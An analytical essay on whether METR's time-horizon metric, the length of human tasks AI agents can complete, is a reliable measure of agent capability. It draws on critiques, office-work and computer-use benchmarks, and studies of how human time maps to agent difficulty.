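Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, 80% reliability is harder to reach on average than on a typical task. Suppose that, at a given length, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a typical task, 97% on an easier one and 35% on a harder one. Its average is 71%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. To average 80%, the agent needs shorter tasks. Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for typical tasks but only 48 seconds for tasks picked at random. METR's figure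 was 15 minutes.

METR researchers replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, since they fit it to every task of a given length. Moss conceded that the curve does not describe the typical task, but did not accept that it fully captures the average either. A statistician who works with METR had fitted a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss had overestimated the spread in difficulty by treating researchers' rough guesses of human time as measurements. Some tasks look unusually hard for their length only because the recorded length is wrong. The average over random tasks still matters to a user who hands over whatever job comes up, and the disagreement shows that the data determine it poorly.

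### A much weaker relation in office work

METR's tasks are mostly software work that a computer can grade. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 AI models on 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. All the tasks had a substantial written part. GPT-5 turned each task into one or more concrete cases, and the models wrote replies to them.

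People with experience in the occupation rated each reply from 1 to 9 and estimated how long a person would need for the task. A rating of 7 or above counted as a success, meaning a manager would accept the reply without edits. Across more than 60,000 ratings, the success rate fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points.

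For comparison, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 1.08 in METR's data. The contrast may be even larger, because the slopes Hilton fitted to METR's results for one AI model at a time averaged 0.86 per unit of natural logarithm, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase. The table shows the effect of making a task ten times as long, starting from a success rate of 60%. The last column shows how many times more steps the longer task would contain if the error rate per step were constant.

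| Relation between length and success | Success on the longer task | Implied increase in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard per human minute | 0.6% | 10 times |
| METR's tasks, one AI model at a time | 17% | 3.5 times |
| METR's tasks, slope of 1.08 | 34% | 2.1 times |
| O\*NET tasks | 53% | 1.2 times |

If steps are what cause failure, a ten-hour O\*NET task has hardly more of them than a one-hour task.

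The tasks in METR's suite that take only seconds don't explain the difference. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99. Subject matter is not an obvious explanation either, since the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, about the same as for all jobs together.

Errors in the estimated times would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27. Mertens and colleagues consider that implausible. Judging by the noise METR has reported, its researchers are typically off by a factor of about two when they estimate a time instead of measuring it. Survey participants may be less careful, but a factor of 5.5 would still be a very large error.

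The format of the tasks seems a better explanation. Each case was about 150 words long and contained all the information the AI model needed. The model could reply in at most 700 words and did not have to open files, run programs or wait for a colleague. A person might spend nine hours of a ten-hour report collecting facts, but here the facts were in the prompt. The model's work was therefore about the same size whether the job would take a person one hour or ten. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should have hurt long tasks most and so made the curve steeper. That is true if longer tasks need longer answers, but the limit also removed most opportunities for errors to accumulate.

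Grading could also matter. A mistake anywhere in a program can make a test fail, but a rater can overlook a mistake in a plausible memo. Suppose raters accept 95% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. If the true success rate fell from 70% on short tasks to 30% on long ones, the share of replies accepted would fall from 78.5% to 56.5%, a drop of 22 percentage points instead of 40. Mertens and colleagues give the most weight to a different explanation, which is that METR's problems are fairly deterministic while open-ended work has many acceptable answers.

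They also interpret the slope in terms of steps. Suppose a task that takes a person time T requires N critical actions, with N growing as T^γ, and an AI model fails if it makes a fatal mistake before completing them. The number of actions it can complete varies between attempts, with a spread s on a logarithmic scale. If that variation follows a logistic distribution, the slope of the success curve is γ/s. A flat curve could therefore mean that longer tasks need few extra critical actions (small γ), or that the number of actions the model can complete varies widely (large s). The curve gives only the ratio γ/s, so the number of steps remains unknown.

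### When a horizon stops being useful

Because the curve is so flat, a small improvement in success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. The leading models in the O\*NET study went from about 60% to 70% success on 1.5-hour tasks between spring 2024 and summer 2025. Based on the fitted slope, the task length at which they reached 60% grew about fortyfold. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

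METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats the relation between human time and AI success as too weak for a time horizon if doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most AI models. A doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8 on METR's own tasks and by about 1.08 on the O\*NET tasks, far below the minimum.

The same analysis covered SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not vary significantly with a job's price, even though price should be a reasonable guide to the hours a job takes. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble those in other software benchmarks, where longer tasks are harder. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the time-horizon method, still had no explanation in a January 2026 note for METR.

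However, a job's price can depend on more than the time it takes. A client might pay more because a bug is urgent or because nobody took the job at a lower price. SWE-Lancer is therefore only weak evidence against using measured hours, but it is a reason not to replace them with a proxy that is merely assumed to track them. METR likewise warns against using a video's length as a proxy, because length barely affects how well AI models answer questions about the video.

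### The objection about fourteen tasks

In the best-known criticism of METR's chart, *How to game the METR plot*, the pseudonymous shash42 (2025) observed that the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours in 2025, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but failed all six tasks of two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have avoided training on for safety reasons. Passing one or two more tasks would have noticeably lengthened the model's horizon. The topics were public, so a developer could also improve its score by training on similar problems.

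Another objection is that human time may add little to an ordinary test score. shash42 calculated horizons using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope, and these followed the same upward trend as METR's. This method would give a model that solved only the long tasks the same horizon as any other model with the same accuracy.

In the discussion, a METR employee replied that the trend appears with other curves as well as the logistic one. It arises because METR's task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while the models' scores rise at a steady rate. The employee added that a single number is a reasonable summary because longer tasks are consistently harder for AI models.

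The choice of unit depends on this last claim. Testing it requires checking whether success on individual tasks falls with human time, which can't be done with a horizon calculated from overall accuracy. Across METR's original suite, human time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success between tasks (R² = 0.83). According to shash42, this figure came largely from tasks that take less than a minute. Another participant removed those tasks and found that R² dropped to 0.51 but the slope hardly changed. Success fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 before.

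One of METR's authors pointed out that R² always drops when the range of task lengths narrows. If every task took 47 minutes, human time could explain none of the variation in AI success. This is a fair answer to the criticism that short tasks created the trend. But someone deciding whether to delegate a two-hour job is working within the narrower range, where human time leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

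### How much the assumptions matter

METR examined its own assumptions in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), using the larger suite. Reasonable alternatives to the original curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian later used this curve as their baseline.

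With the original curve, an agent's horizon can get shorter when its results improve. In one experiment, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The horizon fell to nine hours. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve decline slowly, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply.

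Errors in the human times can make strong agents look better than they are, because many of the longest recorded times are likely to be too high. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Correcting for these errors might reduce Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

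The note also reports how the 50% horizon changes when the publicly available tasks are left out, which is relevant to the charge of gaming. For most AI models, it changed by no more than 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, to about seven hours, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. The drop still supports shash42's point that a few tasks can change a horizon substantially.

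In its reply, METR concluded that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve, and called human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models". METR therefore defends the upward trend well, but largely concedes that the horizon of any one model is imprecise.

### Working backwards from AI results to human time

Timing people is expensive. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to avoid it by inferring how long a task would take a person from how AI models perform on it. Their version of item-response theory gives each task a second number, its discrimination k, which measures how sharply success changes with ability:

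P(success) = σ(k × (a − d))

Liu and colleagues jointly estimated the difficulty of tasks from METR and four other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, where they knew the human times, they fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation. They used this line to convert the difficulty of the other tasks into minutes.

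Two of the benchmarks had human times to compare with the estimates. Experts had sorted the bugs in SWE-bench Verified into four bands of repair time, and the median estimate rose from each band to the next. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time the first human took to solve the problem. These estimates were better than those Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from task descriptions and those based on simple success rates.

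But R² on Cybench was only 0.45. The two figures are compatible if many of the problems took people a similar time, because estimates can then be within a factor of two and still do little to separate longer problems from shorter ones. Liu and colleagues also left out problems that no AI model solved, since they couldn't estimate their difficulty reliably. This excluded any problem that was quick for people but impossible for AI, which would have been the strongest evidence against using human time to predict AI success.

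The straight line is also doubtful in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models, we can't use the models' results to tell them apart.

BRIDGE provides some support for human time as a predictor of AI success on new software and security tasks, because it predicted human times that Liu and colleagues had not used to fit the line. It can't validate human time in fields where nobody has timed people. Another benchmark, GDPval, covers professional work in 44 occupations. BRIDGE assigns human times to GDPval tasks by assuming that the relation from METR's tasks holds there too, but the O\*NET results suggest that it may not.

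Liu and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every six months, and they regard this as independent confirmation of METR's trend. But it is only partly independent, because their method, BRIDGE, uses METR's human times to convert task difficulty into minutes. If those times are wrong for long tasks, BRIDGE's estimates will have the same error. If nearly every AI model fails a task that takes a person five minutes, BRIDGE will estimate that it takes a person many hours, and only timing a person would reveal the mistake.

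## Why human time can mismeasure difficulty for AI agents

Even a perfect measurement of human time would not show which minutes are risky for an AI agent. A person working on a task reads, types, looks things up, waits, tries things that fail, looks at a screen and makes a few decisions that determine the outcome. Agents do some of these things almost instantly, while others are harder for them than for people. Human time can predict an agent's success only if tasks of the same length involve a similar mix of these activities.

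Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts by METR's contractors to see how they spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent 25 to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another.

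The recordings suggest that a ten-minute task can contain between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes of other work. If the share of other work were the same in every task, it would only change the unit of measurement. Its variation may be one reason why difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

### Two tasks of 60 minutes

Suppose a programmer needs an hour for each of two tasks. One is to write tests for 40 simple functions, all following the same pattern. The other is to find out why a shop's website occasionally charges a customer twice, a bug that takes one line to fix. The table gives made-up probabilities that an agent makes a fatal mistake in each activity.

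| Activity | Typing task: human minutes | Typing task: agent's risk | Judgement task: human minutes | Judgement task: agent's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 | 1% | 15 | 2% |
| Looking things up | 8 | 1% | 4 | 1% |
| Typing | 45 | 2% | 1 | practically 0 |
| Deciding | 2 | 1% | 40 | 40% |
| Whole task | 60 | 5% | 60 | 42% |

The hazard rate per human minute is about 0.08% for the typing task and 0.9% for the judgement task, 11 times as high. A researcher who knew only the tasks' lengths would pool them, find an average success rate of 77% and predict 59% for two-hour tasks. The agent's chance of success would actually be 93% with another hour of the same typing and 34% with a second judgement task as hard as the first.

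The human time can also change while the agent's risk of failure stays the same. A programmer who has seen the double-charging fault before might make the decision in five minutes instead of 40. The task would then be 25 minutes long, but the agent would still fail 42% of the time.

### Typing, looking things up and waiting

Human time probably exaggerates risk most for typing. METR reports that agents finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a piece of code all at once, where a person would build it up gradually, and they need to look up fewer things. An hour of human typing may therefore be a single tool call for an agent. That call still carries some risk, especially where every character matters, but the risk need not grow with the time a person would spend typing.

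Agents also remember much that people have to look up. When METR gave contractors issues from its own software, the contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques involved, while the AI models did. But relying on memory is risky. In one of METR's tasks, the instructions mention a local file that documents a programming interface. Kwa and colleagues found that agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the file only after an error. Wrong guesses did little harm there because the error message revealed them. Without such a message, skipping five minutes of reading could make the agent fail the task.

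Waiting adds to human time but usually not to the agent's risk of failure. If a program takes 40 minutes to compile, the agent makes one tool call and receives the result. The exception is work where the situation changes in the meantime. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes a purchase order task in which chat messages change the rules while the agent is working. Agents tended to keep following the rules they had read first. A person would need only a few seconds to read each message, so human time hardly reflects this risk.

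### Trial and error, and the decisions that settle the outcome

A failed attempt adds minutes to a person's time on a task, but the danger for an agent is that it won't notice the failure or won't change its approach. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and found that a GPT-4 agent had kept repeating failed actions in 12 of 31 runs, compared with 2 of 32 for an agent using o1, a later OpenAI model. An hour of trial and error was therefore presumably much riskier for the older model, so a conversion from minutes to risk that fits one model may not fit another.

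The risk of mismeasuring difficulty also depends on how easily an agent can check its guesses. Among tasks of similar human length, two of the hardest for AI models involved working out a hidden function when every query had a cost. An agent fixing a bug with a test suite can try again with almost no penalty.

An agent's success can depend more on a single early decision than on how long the rest of the task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of research papers and made it harder for people. They replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and no longer said which report contained the answer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%.

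The original instructions mentioned "the AR report". The agent often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed an answer. Without the name, it searched more broadly and found the right document more often. The multiplicative model with human minutes as steps would have predicted a fall in the success rate from 34% to about 9%. This is one task that the experimenters altered in several ways at once, so it is little evidence of how common such reversals are. But it shows how a change can more than double the human time while removing the agent's most likely mistake.

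### Perceiving a screen

People can take in a screen at a glance, so looking at it adds little to the time they need for a task. For agents, it has been one of the activities most likely to go wrong. METR compared time horizons across domains using nine existing benchmarks, including ones for science questions, mathematics contests, programming, computer use and video. It used a separate method for self-driving cars.

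METR did not time professionals for this study. It used whatever human times were available, such as the length of recorded demonstrations for desktop tasks. For one set of mathematics problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions. When a benchmark reported results for individual tasks or for easy and hard groups, METR fitted a logistic curve, as it had for software. When only an overall score existed, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

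The assumed slope matters when an agent does badly. If an agent solves 30% of a set of two-minute tasks, its horizon is about 45 seconds with the slope from METR's software tasks, but 17 seconds with half that slope.

Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. For visual computer use, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, and the choice of slope alone can't easily explain a gap that large. In one of the visual benchmarks, the original OSWorld, agents look at screenshots and operate a desktop computer. Its developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures. Clicking can't be the whole explanation, because horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure as text. Progress in visual computer use was about as fast as in software but roughly two years behind.

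A gap this large makes forecasts based on total minutes very unreliable for tasks that mix different kinds of work. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate, with a half-life of 100 minutes for programming and two minutes for operating a screen. It would succeed at a task with 50 minutes of programming 71% of the time. Adding two minutes of screen work would lengthen the task by only 4% but reduce the success rate to 35%.

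The gap may have narrowed since 2025, but it remained in early 2026. In a January note, METR again gave poor perception as one cause of the short horizons for computer use, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Video understanding had the opposite problem, since extra minutes added almost no difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the trend continued, its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between length and difficulty, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which marks the footage needed to answer each question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, which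 was too small to distinguish from zero.

METR suspects that the number of "fundamental steps" in questions about videos doesn't grow with the length of the video. That would fit the multiplicative model if a step is defined as something other than a minute. However, METR tested the videos' running time as a predictor of AI success, and measured human times might predict it better. A person who can skip through a video may answer a question about an hour of footage in two minutes.

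### Short tasks that are hard for agents

OSWorld 2.0 allows a more direct comparison because it estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task. The median estimate is about 1.6 hours. OSWorld 2.0 classifies a task as easy for people if it takes under 30 minutes and hard if it takes over two hours. It classifies a task as easy for agents if five AI models earned more than 70% of the available points on average, and hard if they earned less than 30%.

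| Human time | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Difficulty for agents therefore rises with human time, but many quick tasks are hard for them too. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. These percentages fit a split of 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks. If so, 44.4% is four of the nine easy tasks and 11.1% is one, which is weak evidence about quick tasks in general.

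The developers attribute the mismatch to perception and interaction. In one travel-booking task, an advertisement moves around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent working from a screenshot can choose the right place to click and still miss because the advertisement has since moved. A person can also watch an edited video to see whether it looks right, while an agent that sees only occasional screenshots cannot check it reliably. These steps add only seconds to the human time, but they may determine whether the agent succeeds.

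Agents' step counts followed human time more closely. Agents took 150 steps or fewer in 20.8% of cases on tasks that were easy for people, but never on hard ones. The share of cases with 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% on easy tasks to 42.9% on hard ones. Human time therefore seems a reasonable guide to how much an agent has to do, but a poorer guide to how risky each action is. Some of the increase in steps may come from agents struggling on long tasks, because the counts include detours.

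Success was also low at every length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no task longer than 163 minutes. On METR's software tasks, the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies 94% success on a 45-minute task if the slope is β = 1. Part of the difference comes from the office tasks' strict scoring, which required an agent to pass an average of 27 checks per task. But a user who applied the software horizon to this kind of office work would still greatly overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

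### What the person already knows

On issues from METR's own software, the contractors' times predicted AI success better than the maintainers' much shorter times did. Two of the issues show that the agreement between the contractors' times and AI success can be partly a coincidence.

One issue involved a plotting program that crashed because it could not find a file. The other required writing simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers needed about five minutes for each, while contractors needed 81 minutes for the first and 93 for the second, so the issues were similar in length by either standard. Yet o1 scored an average of 0.875 out of 1 on the first and zero in all eight attempts on the second. Across three AI models, none of about 30 attempts at the comments succeeded.

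Kwa and colleagues observed that unfamiliar tools slowed the contractors, whereas the AI models struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. The time contractors took may therefore predict AI success well on average, even though they spent much of it learning things the models did not need to learn. If models get better at handling context, contractor time could become a poor predictor even if people take just as long as before.

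Even experts' estimates can depend on context. The time bands for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. When METR gave contractors four bugs from the under-15-minute band, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

### Messy tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can grade. To estimate how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messy and counted how many each task had. The features include a situation that changes by itself, irreversible mistakes, a limited resource, and no way to check an answer. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

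At the same human length, each additional feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Extending this trend in a straight line would put the success rate for a research paper 47 to 96 points below the rate for an average METR task of the same length, but the trend surely can't continue that far, since most success rates would become negative. METR also has no tasks that messy. The effect may be exaggerated too, because the researchers chose features they expected to cause trouble for current models.

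Between January 2023 and May 2025, AI models' success rates on tasks that take humans under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points, for both messy and tidy tasks. Messiness seems to have made tasks of the same human length harder for the models without slowing their progress, at least over this limited range.

### Work that the tests do not grade

An agent's success rate also depends on how much of the person's work counts towards success. A programmer who fixes a bug may spend part of the time on documentation, formatting and new tests. If an automatic grader checks only whether the program works, that time adds to the task's measured length even though the agent can skip the extra work and still pass.

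In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs, close to the 43% that METR's curve would give for a 59-minute horizon and β = 1. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to use.

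Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish each one, about a third of the original 1.3 hours. So the agent could be counted as succeeding at a task with that much work still to do. The estimate is rough, since it covers only four submissions and the reviewers were not the maintainers.

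*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a larger study by METR, found similar but less extreme results. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without being told who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. They also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that had been merged into the projects. After adjusting for this, METR found that the AI models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when the tests did.

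Some rejected changes were only untidy, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code. METR doesn't see the gap as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. For an error model, the human time and the grading have to cover the same work. An error rate fitted to automatic tests will be too low for a user who needs code that maintainers would accept.

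### Human time and a different kind of mind

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether time measures difficulty even for people. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. According to the essay, there is no coherent sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard. Digging a canal, factoring a huge number and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult in such different ways that comparing their difficulty in hours may mean very little.

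One commenter replied that shovelling and polar travel take a long time mainly because they repeat the same actions, whereas a longer time in the tasks METR cares about would reflect more searching, planning and learning from mistakes. This is a reasonable defence of METR's choice of tasks, but it means that someone has to judge how the time in a task is spent before using its length as a measure of difficulty.

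The essay's second objection is that people can write precise, automatically checkable tests mainly for problems they already understand well. Developers can train AI models on such problems, so progress on them may overstate progress on other problems. METR's results on messiness and grading are consistent with this, although they concern how well models perform more than how fast they improve.

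Another commenter explained why human time might order tasks wrongly for an AI model. Working memory limits much of what people can do, so it is closely related to their general ability. It might hardly matter for aliens with much larger working memories, because something else would limit them. AI models may be in a similar position. A person might need an hour to cross-check figures in a long document that fits entirely into a model's context, but click on a moving button without noticing any difficulty. The essay's author agreed that AI minds may need different measures, but said that people remain the main source of evidence about how capable agents work.

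The most direct defence of METR in the comments treats the growth of time horizons as an empirical regularity, so it doesn't depend on any theory of difficulty. The comparison is with scaling laws, by which a language model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size and training data. Those laws proved useful although nobody had derived from first principles why lower error should improve so many abilities. The essay's author thought the evidence was stronger for scaling laws than for the time-horizon trend, and doubted that either trend predicts when a particular new ability will arrive.

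For software tasks, this defence is largely convincing. Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI models on average, and this relationship has held for models of very different ability. We can use it for similar tasks without knowing why it holds. But it is a weaker guide to any single task, because tasks that take people the same time still vary widely in difficulty.

Outside software, whether longer tasks are harder for agents has to be tested separately for each kind of work. METR's study of other domains found similar growth in several of them, which supports using horizons to track progress. One commenter judged that the study raised the odds of the approach working across domains from even to perhaps 2 to 1. But it also found that an hour of human work can correspond to very different levels of difficulty for an agent, and the labour-market study found that longer office tasks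 were hardly more difficult. A user therefore can't infer from a trend in software how much risk an hour of unfamiliar work carries. Someone has to run agents on that kind of work and check whether they fail more often on the longer tasks.
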